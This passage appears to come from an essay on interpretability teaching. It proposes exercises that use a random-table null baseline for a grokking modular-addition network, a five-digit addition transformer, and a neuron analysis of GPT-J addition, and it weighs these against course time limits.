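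*Grokking Modular Arithmetics*, an online tutorial with a network that trains in about a minute, suggests using a random operation as a null hypothesis, a comparison case with nothing to find. In a random 113-by-113 table, the training entries give no information about the held-out ones, so a network can only memorise and should get about 0.9 percent of the held-out entries right by chance.

Students would run the entire standard analysis on a memorising network and list every plot that they might have mistaken for evidence of an algorithm. They can calculate a random baseline in advance. If the embedding consisted of independent random numbers, each of the 56 frequencies would account for about 1.8 percent of its variation on average, and the largest would typically account for only about 2.2 percent. A memorising network may differ from this baseline, and students should measure how much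 before they interpret a peak in another network.

This task also leads to the open problem of how the addition network memorises. Nanda includes it in his list of unfinished work and suggests that networks trained on random labels are the easiest place to start. A good answer might identify where the memorised information is stored and admit that how it is stored is still unclear. A marking scheme could give as much credit for stating the limits of the evidence as for proposing a mechanism. The unofficial twelve-week course already has students record those limits.

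The change at epoch 43,000 would be a suitable extension to the exercise. The training record that Balcells downloaded covers 50,000 epochs, so students could compare the network before and after the change. The teacher would have no model answer, and students would have to decide for themselves how much they could claim from the evidence.

### Continuing with a language model

A follow-up exercise on ordinary addition would most directly address the false impression that explanations of networks are usually complete. Going straight to a language model may be too large a step, and a good intermediate stage would be another of Nanda's toy networks, a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers and writes the answer one digit at a time. During training, it improves suddenly on each digit separately, and the order changes from run to run. Nanda's preliminary analysis suggested that the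 network uses a variant of the trigonometric algorithm, but he did not work it out fully. Students could try to explain how the network computes one digit and check which parts of their explanation apply to the others.

They could then move to GPT-J, whose weights take up about 12 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and fit on a single data-centre graphics card. A sample task would have four parts:

1. Run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and look for patterns in the errors.
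2. Choose one neuron that affects the answers and plot its activation over the two inputs.
3. Using half of the sums, describe the neuron once as a combination of waves and once as a simple rule, such as "active when the answer ends in 5".
4. Compare how well the two descriptions predict the neuron's activation on the other half, and report how much neither of them explains.

This task would introduce students to the disagreement over whether language models add with waves or with many separate rules, without requiring them to settle it. It would also give them real mistakes to study, which the addition network cannot provide.

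Time is the main obstacle. In the May–June programme, some participants told ARENA that they and others had got only about halfway through the interpretability material. A course is therefore more likely to replace part of the exercise than to add to it. The prewritten section on training would be the easiest to shorten. Refuting the wrong explanation could take its place with almost no extra time, but the work on GPT-J would probably need a day of its own.
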